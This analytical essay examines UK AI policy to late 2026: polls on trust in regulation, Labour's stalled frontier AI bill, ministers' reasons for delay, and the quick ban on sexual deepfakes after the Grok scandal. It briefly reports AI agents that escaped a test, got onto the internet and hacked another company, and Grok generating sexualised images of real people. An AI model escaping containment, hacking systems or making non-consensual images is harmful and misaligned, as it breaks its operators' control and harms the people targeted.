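British and German respondents both answered by telephone in the first months of 2025, so their answers are fairly easy to compare. Most Americans on Pew's panel answer online. People tend to give more polite answers to an interviewer than they do online, which may account for some of Britain's 13-point lead over the United States. The date also matters, because supporters of the governing party were more trusting than other people in most of the countries, and Britain has since changed its prime minister.

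In the UK, 13% of respondents were unsure, compared with 10% in Germany and 9% in the United States. Excluding these respondents raises trust to 66% in the UK, 78% in Germany and 48% in the United States, so the order of the countries stays the same and the gap between Britain and Germany hardly changes.

Outside the United States, the survey averaged about 1,180 respondents per country. With samples of that size, sampling error alone could produce a difference of about four points between two countries, or somewhat more after weighting. The UK ranks tenth of the 25, but seven countries lie within four points of it, from Turkey at 60% to Poland at 53%. The results therefore support placing Britain in the middle of the table, but not specifically tenth.

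India's 89% needs the most caution. Of all Indian respondents, 71% told an interviewer face to face that they had "a lot" of trust. National pride, a habit of choosing the strongest answer and wariness about criticising the state could each have raised the figure. None of these is likely to explain why Germans trust their country more than Britons trust theirs, so that difference remains after all the checks.

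Within Britain, 67% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted the UK to regulate it effectively, compared with 47% of those who were mainly concerned. The group with more reason to want swift intervention therefore has less faith in the country that would carry it out. Some of them may prefer rules made elsewhere. Five years after Britain left the EU, 56% of Britons trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, about the same share as trusted the UK.

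## The AI law Labour promised in 2024

Before the general election of July 2024, Labour promised a law on advanced AI. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, quotes the manifesto's pledge of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the same sentence, Labour promised to ban creating sexually explicit deepfakes, which Parliament has since done. By December 2026 Labour had governed for 29 months, under two prime ministers, without introducing the law on powerful models.

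### How the bill slipped

In the King's Speech on 17 July 2024, which set out the government's plans for the new session of Parliament, the King said that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful AI models. This was weaker than the manifesto commitment, and the accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, sounded firmer in November, when he told a *Financial Times* conference that a law would come within the next year. It would turn the companies' voluntary promises about testing into legal duties and make AISI independent of ministers.

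The government then shifted its emphasis to growth. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government in January 2025, made 50 recommendations, mostly about building data centres, opening up public data and getting companies and public services to use AI. It said ministers should keep funding AISI, but it described Britain's light regulation as an advantage over stricter countries and warned that bad rules could keep useful AI out of fields such as medicine. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, welcomed the plan and said Britain would test and understand AI before regulating it, two months after Kyle had promised a law within the year.

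The *Guardian*'s *UK delays plans to regulate AI* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill until at least the summer. They had hoped to publish it before Christmas, but Donald Trump's new administration disliked AI regulation and ministers didn't want to drive AI companies away. By June, according to the *Guardian*'s *UK ministers delay AI regulation*, they were planning a much broader bill that would also cover copyright, and no bill would reach Parliament before its next session.

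When MPs debated AI safety on 10 December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025), Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee, said that the new technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had assured the committee she would legislate where she saw a need but had not committed to an AI bill. Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives, said Kendall had suggested there would be no "generally applicable" AI law in this Parliament. The manifesto had promised a narrower bill, which ministers could still have pursued, but they had already merged it into a broader one and did not revive it when they gave up on that.

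Rough found in October that the government had still not introduced the promised AI law in the session that began in 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 does let ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used that power by then.

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026. That summer, AI agents repeatedly did things their operators had not intended. In one case, agents from an OpenAI model escaped a test, got onto the internet and hacked another AI company. On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Nine days later Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also denied sending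 cabinet colleagues a letter about AI regulation the week before.

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. That same month, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (PoliticsHome, 2026) reported that Narayan was looking for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism".

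The government did take one step towards compulsion. In mid-October it proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already going through Parliament, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. On 30 November, Burnham told MPs that the bill would let ministers add further requirements, but admitted that it did not fully deal with the wider problems of AI, Business Quarter reported.

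Asked on the same occasion about a dedicated AI bill, Burnham said international principles should come first. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his four principles: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check developers' work, and AI serves the public good and stays out of the wrong hands. He wants the G20 countries to agree to them at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. The government has not set a date for a British AI law.

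### Why ministers and companies want to wait

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argued against a law on safety grounds on 6 December. Britain builds few of the most advanced models, so it has to see other countries' models to know what is coming, and AISI depends on companies' goodwill for that access. Officials fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if the government creates a regulator, as Constantin noted in reporting the interview. The state would then know less about the threat the law was meant to protect the public from.

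The law might also leave the country worse defended against cyberattacks. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) reported that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and fix 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 government departments. Attackers will have good models whatever Parliament decides, so on this argument defenders need theirs without delay.

A second reason is that many developers are beyond the reach of British law. The business committee, which wants legislation, concedes that most of the leading models come from firms based in the United States and China. Developers also release some models openly, so anyone can download and run them. A British law would bind companies that have a London office and already talk to AISI, but it would do little about a model hosted on a foreign server. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett,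 2026) quotes Reynolds as saying that dealing with the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law. He also thinks that having rules but nobody to regulate is as bad for a country as having companies but no rules.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan (2026) argued that laws matter less than the people who enforce them. He said that Parliament passed laws in the early nineteenth century to protect children in mills, but the state had no means to enforce them. The state created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors, only in 1833. He described AISI as today's equivalent of that inspectorate and argued that a country with experts can act faster and more sensibly than one with only a statute.

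Companies add their own arguments, which they have made most fully about the EU's AI Act. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It said the code created legal uncertainty, went beyond the Act, and would hold back the models and the European businesses that build on them. In the same month more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, asked the EU to pause parts of the Act for two years because the detailed rules weren't ready. Companies that operate worldwide also dislike meeting slightly different duties in each country. And a law that defines "powerful" models by, say, the computing power used in training can be out of date within a year or two.

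The law would apply only to a "handful" of very large firms, so the common complaint that regulation crushes small firms has little force against it. But small firms could suffer indirectly. Denise, the payroll owner in Wigan, will never train a frontier model, but the software she buys may depend on one. If the developer launches late in Britain, she gets her update late.

For ordinary customers, the EU's experience makes Reynolds's fear look overstated. The main American developers still sell there under the AI Act, though they have sometimes arrived late. Google opened its Bard chatbot to British users in March 2023 but to EU users only in July, after questions from the Irish data protection regulator. Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, however, so it has less bargaining power.

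For AISI, though, receiving a model late could be as bad as being refused it, because AISI can't do pre-release testing on a model that arrives a month after release. The EU's experience offers little reassurance, since its Act doesn't require companies to give every new model to a government laboratory before launch. The main question is whether American companies, or the American government, would tolerate a British law that did, which nobody has tried.

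The argument about reach is strong against a law that tries to control how companies build AI, but much weaker against one that controls what they sell in Britain. German carmakers meet British safety standards without British inspectors running their factories. The main gap in such a law is openly released models. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Reynolds himself says the most advanced models appear first in the United States and only later in China. If that lag continues, a law covering American companies' commercial models would reach the most capable models first.

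Narayan's history equally supports his critics. An Act of Parliament gave the four inspectors of 1833 the power to enter mills, while AISI, with more than a hundred specialists, still has to ask companies for access to their models. The clause in the cyber bill suggests that some ministers see this too, and it is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's position. If seeking powers over foreign AI firms risks losing access to their models, the government took that risk in October. It may think companies are more likely to accept a reserve power than a duty that applies to every model.

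Delaying the law also has drawbacks. Onwurah, who once worked for the communications regulator, told MPs that governments had held back from regulating the internet in order to support innovation, and that a few large companies had ended up dominating it, without the safety or variety people might have wanted. Spencer, whose party is wary of EU-style rules, complained that the government's inconsistency was putting off investors. Companies can plan for a strict law, or for a firm promise not to pass one, more easily than for a bill that has seemed about a year away since 2024.

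### How polls entered the debate

*TIME* magazine reported ControlAI's figures in February 2025. In *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI*, Perrigo (2025) wrote that the public wanted far stricter rules than its government did. The contrast was fair, but the ban in the headline had the least support of the ten measures in ControlAI's summary, at 60%. A safety regime, which 87% supported, was closer to what Labour had promised.

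Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP and former minister, cited a survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes in the December 2025 debate in Parliament. She said 72% of people would be more comfortable with AI if it was "properly regulated". This was more careful than some of the institutes' own publicity, although she added the word "properly". But she introduced the figure as "public demand for regulation", and later in the speech asked for a timeline for an AI bill that would require frontier models to be evaluated before release. The 72% had picked regulation from a list of things that would make them more comfortable with AI in general. That supports her other argument, that people will take up AI more readily if there are rules, but it is very weak evidence of support for compulsory testing. The polls that asked about testing directly would have supported her better.

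Shockat Adam, an independent MP, cited an American poll to warn that public support doesn't protect a bill from lobbying by the companies it would bind. He said that four in five Americans had supported a Californian bill to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm from AI, but that intense lobbying had stopped it. Because the poll was of Americans, it doesn't show what Britons want.

ControlAI has also influenced Parliament more directly than through polling. One Labour MP pointed out its staff in the public gallery during that December debate. In January 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron told the Lords that the group had helped him prepare a speech on superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath thanked it for its support as he opened a debate on an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, 2026). ControlAI also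 drew up the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, because the government controls most of Parliament's time, but they get a proposal written down and discussed.

The Tony Blair Institute drew nearly the opposite lesson from similar public opinion, and wanted the government to build trust in AI without passing a single, all-encompassing bill. A minister could cite its work as survey evidence for the policy of late 2026, since low trust can justify either a new law or a campaign of reassurance, depending on what one thinks the public lacks.

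Ministers have generally not disputed the polls. Reynolds acknowledged that people want ministers to act on AI safety, but argued that a law would be the wrong way to do it. In his Imperial College speech, Narayan said the public was "right to expect" the government to take the risks seriously, and promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but not to rely on law alone. Westminster Brief reported that when peers asked about superintelligence, the minister pointed to AISI's research on whether people could keep control of such systems. In each case the government accepted that people want protection and claimed to be providing it by other means.

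This is a better answer than saying that the public doesn't care, because people who want to be safe presumably care less about how that is achieved. But many of the polls did ask how. In the UK Compass survey, 85% preferred stronger laws and 10% preferred voluntary guidelines. Britain still relies largely on voluntary cooperation for frontier AI.

### "Most people want regulation, so government should legislate now"

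Campaigners rarely spell out the steps between a poll and a bill. To get from one to the other, all four of these claims have to be true:

1. The public's preference for regulating AI is stable.
2. It is a preference for the kind of law that Parliament would be passing.
3. People want that law now.
4. The government should do what people want.

A sceptic will say that most people have barely thought about AI regulation and make up an answer when asked. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the American political scientist Philip Converse found that many people interviewed several times over four years gave answers that seemed to change at random. A steady headline figure doesn't rule this out, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the public firmly wants AI rules, 10% firmly doesn't, and 30% picks a side at random.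 Every poll would find about 75% in favour and 25% against, even though about 15% of people would change sides between one poll and the next.

But firm supporters in this imaginary public still outnumber firm opponents by six to one. Random answers pull a result towards 50%, so they make a large majority look smaller than it is among people who have made up their minds. The real British majority has also appeared in polls by different companies over several years, and people who attended three workshops on AI in health care still put safety first. Its size is much less stable than its direction, since it shrinks when a question mentions weaker growth or a Chinese lead. A pollster would have to ask the same people the same question twice to find those who answer at random.

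Three quite different laws have been proposed, and people can cite the same headline about "regulation" in support of any of them, so it doesn't show whether the public prefers the law Labour promised.

| Proposal | What it would do | Closest poll result |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's pledge of 2024 | Bind the few companies developing the most powerful models | 82% for compulsory testing of advanced models by AISI |
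| Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026 | Ban the most dangerous uses of AI, regulate others by risk and create a regulator | 89% call independent regulation important |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Prevent the development of superintelligence | 60% for prohibiting smarter-than-human AI |

Sobel chairs the human rights committee and also introduced ControlAI's bill, so one MP can want more than one of these. But a respondent who supports regulation may be thinking of none of them. She may be thinking of a scammer who copied her daughter's voice, and Labour's promised law would have done little about such scams. If ministers passed it and told her they had regulated AI, she might reasonably feel misled.

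Pollsters have asked about the main parts of a frontier law separately, and compulsory testing is among the most popular. These polls probably overstate support, because their sponsors wanted regulation and the questions mentioned no drawbacks. Even so, compulsory testing would still have a majority if support were 30 points lower. The evidence of public support is reasonably strong for Labour's original pledge, weaker for a ban on superintelligence, and very weak for "an AI bill" with no specified contents.

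Few surveys measure whether people want an AI law now. In a 2024 Public First poll, 70% said AI companies should become legally liable now, but 56% wanted caution about new laws, so some respondents held both views. Support for the government's position is even harder to test, because the government is offering to wait for an international agreement rather than for the risks to become clearer. Someone who thinks no country can manage AI alone might find that sensible, and the polls cited in Parliament don't rule out public support for it.

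The best answer to this is that little time would remain before the next general election, which must take place by August 2029. If the G20 agrees Burnham's principles on schedule in November 2027, ministers would then have to consult on a bill, draft it and get it through both Houses, which can easily take 18 months in total. Any delay would push the law past the election. "International principles first" may therefore mean "not in this Parliament", a much less popular message. Burnham has also acknowledged that AI may move too fast to wait for the summit.

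People who wanted to wait for evidence now have some, too. When Starmer proposed in January 2025 to test AI before regulating it, the worst dangers were mostly predictions. After the summer of 2026, Narayan told Parliament that agents could increasingly act on their own and might go beyond their instructions, and Burnham told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" (quoted in Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). Someone who sincerely wanted to wait until the risks were clearer could now decide that they are. But nobody can say how many have, and the claim that most people want the law now remains the weakest of the four.

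**Should the government follow the public?** Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that an MP owed them his judgement as well as his effort, and betrayed them if he gave it up to their opinion. British governments have often acted on that view. Parliament suspended hanging for murder in 1965, for example, while most people told pollsters they wanted to keep it. AI looks like a fair case for judgement, since it is technical and the stakes are high. The poll questions behind the most quoted figures also never mentioned Reynolds's worry that American companies will keep their newest models away from Britain. People might or might not accept that risk if pollsters asked them about it.

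Burke's principle that representatives should decide after studying a matter doesn't obviously favour ministers, however, because other parliamentarians have studied AI and can judge it too. The human rights committee, which has Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and independent members, took evidence for more than a year and supported an AI bill. The business committee's MPs, also from three parties, asked for new legal duties on developers.

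Labour also promised the law in its manifesto, which commits it in a way that a poll doesn't. Parties ask for votes on the basis of their manifestos, and by convention the House of Lords doesn't block a bill that the winning party promised in one. Few people can have voted Labour because of half a sentence about AI, and circumstances change, but a government that drops a pledge for those reasons would normally say so. This one has instead kept the subject "under consideration".

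The polls give good support to the claim that most people would welcome binding rules on the most powerful models, and the manifesto gives the government a reason to act on it. Together they justify demanding that ministers either set a date or explain openly why they have abandoned the promise. They don't establish that ministers should legislate immediately whatever the risk to Britain's access, because that depends on a judgement about American companies and the American government that can't be drawn from a survey of the British public.

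### How little AI counts at the ballot box

The ONS survey of June 2026 helps explain why the government can disappoint such a large majority with so little trouble. Asked about the important issues facing the country, 88% of adults chose the cost of living, 78% the NHS and 70% the economy. Those figures add up to 236%, so respondents chose more than two issues on average, and many chose a long list. When people can choose so many issues, one can score well even if nobody is very worried about it.

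In the UK Compass survey of December 2025, 85% of respondents wanted stronger AI laws, but AI came in the low single digits when they were asked which issues mattered most. If 3% chose AI, they would make up less than 4% of those who wanted stronger laws, even if all of them supported such laws. Most supporters of stronger laws therefore thought other issues mattered more.

In a constituency where 45,000 people vote, 1,350 would put AI first if the share there were 3%. If a quarter of them would change their vote over it, the MP would have roughly 340 votes at stake. On the same assumptions, the cost of living, at 29%, would put about 3,260 at stake. Denise, for example, would support AI rules in any survey but vote on business rates. For Labour to lose the 340, most of them would also need another party to vote for. In the December debate, the Liberal Democrats asked when the AI bill would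 come and proposed an international AI safety agency, but the Conservatives attacked the delay without asking for the bill.

These figures may understate how much AI matters to people, because some may name a different issue when AI is behind their worry. Someone who fears losing her job to a chatbot may answer "the economy" or "employment", and someone who lost savings to a voice-cloning scammer may answer "crime". Ministers can respond to these worries with training schemes and fraud squads, so the worries don't push them towards a frontier AI law in particular. The UK Compass figure is also a year old and predates the summer's incidents and the autumn cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Concern about AI has very probably risen since then, from a low base.

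Political scientists have found the same pattern on many other subjects. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined several hundred changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. Policy didn't change in about a third of cases. When it did, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two thirds of the time, and more often on issues people cared about. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared opinion with law on 39 policies across the American states. States with more support for a policy were more likely to have it, but the law matched majority opinion only about half the time. It matched more often on prominent issues.

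In American states, a veto or a rival chamber can stop a popular bill. A British government with a large Commons majority faces far fewer obstacles, so when it leaves a popular bill out of its programme, it has usually chosen to. In *The Dynamics of Political Attention* (2009), Will Jennings and Peter John compared four decades of Queen's Speeches with the problems that people told pollsters were most important, and found that the government's agenda tended to follow the public's. An issue that hardly anyone names as the most important is therefore unlikely to appear in the speech, even if many people would approve of a law on it.

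Low public attention also gives business more influence. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010), Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. These rules matter a great deal to managers but interest few other people. Managers usually got their way because politicians who didn't understand the subject relied on their expertise. AI companies are in an even better position, since the British government needs their models as well as their advice. Culpepper found that managers' advantage shrinks once the public starts paying attention, which is presumably one reason ControlAI works so hard to get peers to talk about extinction.

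Yet the government hasn't ignored AI. The latest Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier models and strengthening cyber defences, and Burnham now chairs a cabinet committee on the subject. Another American political scientist, V. O. Key, offered an explanation in *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961). Politicians pay attention to what he called latent opinion, the opinions that voters don't hold strongly today but would if something went wrong. Burnham therefore has a reason to support AISI even if voters give him no credit for it in a quiet year, because after a disaster they would ask what it had done to prevent it.

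Latent opinion puts less pressure on ministers to pass a frontier AI law, because they can imagine voters being angry with them whether they pass one or not. If a law kept the newest chatbot out of Britain, the half of the population that uses AI every week would find out within days and know whom to blame, whereas nobody would know if it had prevented an accident. A cautious minister who weighs the possible blame on each side will spend money on testing and leave the companies alone, even if he shares the support for regulation found in polls.

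A visible accident can change that calculation quickly, though the law that follows tends to be about that accident. After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham ordered a review of every department's cyber defences and promised an amendment to the cyber bill on whether its rules should cover government services. These were sensible responses to a cyberattack, but they did not bring binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models any closer.

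## Quick action on sexual deepfakes in 2026

Labour's manifesto promised a law on the most powerful AI models and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The law has been delayed, but ministers brought the ban into force on 6 February 2026, about six weeks after a scandal began over Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X.

### What happened on X

Users gave Grok a photo of a real person with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok replied in public with the altered picture. Most targets were women and girls, and some were children. The non-profit AI Forensics studied images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of these people presented as women. The figures don't show how many of the people shown had consented.

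Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. X soon announced that it had stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cites reports that on 15 January people in Britain could still generate images of real people in swimwear. Reuters also found Grok producing sexualised images even when users told it the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The UK government nevertheless said in a press release that ministers' criticism had "led to the function being removed".

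The investigation covered Grok on X but not the separate Grok service run by Musk's AI company, xAI. As Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February, the Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. It doesn't cover a chatbot that talks to one person at a time, doesn't search the internet and can't make pornography. Even when the Act applies to a chatbot, it doesn't cover everything the chatbot generates. Ofcom could therefore investigate X over an illegal image posted there, but not xAI for creating the same image in a private chat. Data protection law did apply to xAI, and also on 3 February the Information Commissioner's Office opened its own investigation into both companies, including how they had developed Grok.

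Ofcom opened its investigation into X quickly but has not finished it. It planned to test X and Grok in February and March using its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, after X fixed a fault that had let some unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that nine months after opening the case, the regulator had still not issued a provisional decision, which X could respond to before a final one. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to block a site, though it says the law sets a high bar for this because blocking affects freedom of expression.

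### Old powers and new ones

Much of the law that ministers relied on already existed. The table compares the position just before the scandal with that in December 2026.

| Measure | Before the scandal | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on sharing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones | In force | In force |
| Platforms' duty to tackle illegal content | In force since March 2025 | In force |
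| Ban on creating or requesting such images of adults | Passed in 2025 but not in force | In force since 6 February |
| Ban on making or supplying "nudification" tools | None | In force since 29 June |
| Removal of reported images | Swiftly, with no fixed deadline | Act sets a 48-hour limit; changes to Ofcom's codes still to come |
| Automated detection of known images | Proposed by Ofcom | Expected of certain platforms since 30 September |
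| Illegal-content duties for all standalone chatbots | None | Power to impose them, not yet used |

*Non-consensual Intimate Images*, by the law firm Wiggin, recalls that Parliament adopted the creation offence in June 2025 but that it was not brought into force straight away, and critics accused ministers of acting too slowly. Bringing it into force required only a short order, *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, which the government made on 15 January. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told MPs that the offence would also become a "priority offence", which obliges platforms to act before anyone complains.

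The 48-hour rule did need new legislation. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced it on 19 February. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson tabled the amendments on 20 March, according to his letter to his Conservative counterpart, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2026). They were added to the Crime and Policing Bill, which had reached its last stage in the Lords and became law on 29 April, ten weeks after the announcement. *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, by the law firm DWF, lists online takedown among the parts of the Act already in force. But in September Ofcom was still planning to consult on how its codes should reflect the deadline, and expected to do so by the end of the year.

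The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also made it a crime to make or supply a tool for producing intimate images of people, with up to three years in prison. Under section 99, the test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the tool was for that use. An app advertised as a way to undress people in photos would clearly meet this test. A general image generator is a harder case, because people also use it for birthday cards and kitchen designs. Its maker also has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making such images without consent.

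Automated detection works by "hash matching", which turns a known image into a digital fingerprint and looks for the same fingerprint in what people upload. Ofcom added it to the codes in May 2026, after a consultation that began the year before (*Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images*, 2026). Hash matching can stop copies of an image from spreading, but it can't recognise a picture that Grok has just made, because nobody has recorded its fingerprint.

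Action on standalone chatbots has taken longest. The April Act gave ministers a power to bring them under the Online Safety Act, and on 8 December the government opened a seven-week consultation on how to use it. *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (Reuters, 2026) stresses that the question is how to close the gap in the law rather than whether to. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) says regulations will follow in 2027. The proposals cover audio generators and address fraud, among other harms. This makes them more relevant than a frontier AI law to the problem that worries Denise, the payroll owner whose daughter's voice a scammer copied.

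### Which came first, the polls or the decisions?

Opinium's *Research on AI-generated content regulation* is the survey closest to the events. Opinium questioned 2,040 UK adults online from 4 to 6 February and weighted the answers to represent the country demographically and politically. It asked who should prevent online harms, and whether people supported compulsory AI safety standards, stronger powers for regulators, education about AI-generated content and new laws against creating sexual images without consent. Opinium's summary lists these topics but doesn't give levels of support.

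When Opinium's survey began, Ofcom had been investigating X for more than three weeks and the government had already signed the order on the creation offence, which came into force on the survey's last day. The results can't have influenced either decision. They could have influenced the 48-hour rule, announced 13 days later, but there is no sign that they did. In its press release, the government justified the rule by citing its pledge to halve violence against women and girls within a decade and the images on Grok. YouGov's February poll on AI development took place on the day of Starmer's announcement, too late to have informed it.

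YouGov asked its question about Donald Trump in 2025, before all these decisions, so the result was not a reaction to the Grok scandal, although English and colleagues mention the scandal in their paper. Britons favoured enforcing the rules on big technology companies, even at the risk of annoying Trump, by 75% to 9%. In the same research, only 5% thought social media rules were too tight. Ministers who acted against X in January therefore had little reason to fear that the public would side with the company.

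X was close to the kind of case YouGov described, since Musk had worked for Trump's administration. Even so, the 75% is weaker evidence of resistance to American pressure than it seems. YouGov's question mentioned annoying the president, which does most people no harm, but not a tariff on British cars or the loss of access to new AI models, either of which could follow if he were annoyed enough. Britain's majority was the largest among the nine publics YouGov asked, but it was effectively level with Australia's, which was one point lower.

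Labour's two promises had similar public support but different outcomes. In ControlAI's polls, 86% supported a ban on non-consensual deepfakes in October 2023, and 82% supported compulsory testing of advanced models in January 2025. The polls were more than a year apart, but a four-point gap can hardly explain why the deepfake ban became law and compulsory testing didn't even become a bill. Nor can public support explain why ministers left the creation offence unused for months and then brought it into force in January 2026. They acted once thousands of people could see the images, without any sudden change in opinion.

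The order of events rules out a survey as the cause of the January decisions, but public opinion may still have mattered less directly. It may have helped to put the deepfake ban in the manifesto, and ministers didn't need a poll to guess how voters would react if they did nothing about sexualised pictures of children.

### Why the government could move fast

Most of the quick steps were possible because of slower work done earlier. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing, expects full implementation only by mid-2027. Ofcom could open an investigation within a week of contacting X because X's duties on illegal content had been in force since March 2025. The government moved at an ordinary pace where the law had a gap. Kendall told MPs in December 2025, before the scandal, that the government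 would look at how to regulate chatbots, and a year later it was consulting on the details.

The harm was also easy to see and describe. Grok posted its pictures publicly, so journalists and MPs could check the complaints themselves, and the women pictured could say what had happened. Intimate image abuse was already a familiar problem. David Wright, who runs the online safety charity SWGfL, said in a September announcement by Ofcom (2026) that its research suggested more than 369,000 women in the UK experience it each year. The rule that Grok's users had broken was simple too, and a platform can understand without new AI safety research that it shouldn't undress people in pictures without their consent.

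Hardly anyone claimed that the ban would hurt the economy. Platforms must pay for moderators and detection software, which may burden smaller ones, but no minister was going to defend nudification apps on economic grounds. X said it was restricting the feature, so the government didn't face a company openly arguing to keep it.

### What a frontier AI law would lack

A law on the most powerful models would have few of these advantages. Its main purpose would be to prevent accidents that haven't happened yet, so most of the people it would protect can't yet appear on the news as victims. The rogue AI agents of summer 2026 did have victims, including a company that one group hacked. But an attack on a company's computers is harder to picture than an altered photo of a neighbour, and the developer holds much of the evidence and has no duty to report it.

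There is also no agreed test of whether a model is safe enough that is as simple as a court asking whether a woman consented to a picture. And the claimed downside of regulating models, that Britain could lose access to the newest ones, is large. X had no comparable leverage over the government, which doesn't need Grok's image editor to defend its computer systems.

The missing legal framework is the disadvantage Parliament could most easily remove. If Parliament passes the inspection clause Smith describes in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, ministers could respond to the next serious incident with powers they already hold, as they did with the creation offence. The 48-hour rule also shows that ministers can add a substantial new duty to a bill already in Parliament within weeks when they want to.

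Even with a reserve power of this kind, the government would still be reacting to harm. The creation offence and the 48-hour rule came after the damage was public, and neither required anyone to accept slower AI development, so they are weak evidence of support for swift intervention. The stronger law in February came too late for the women whose pictures Grok altered in December, though it could protect others. Campaigners for a frontier law fear accidents so large that a law passed six weeks later would be of little use, and in the Grok case ministers acted only after the harm had occurred.
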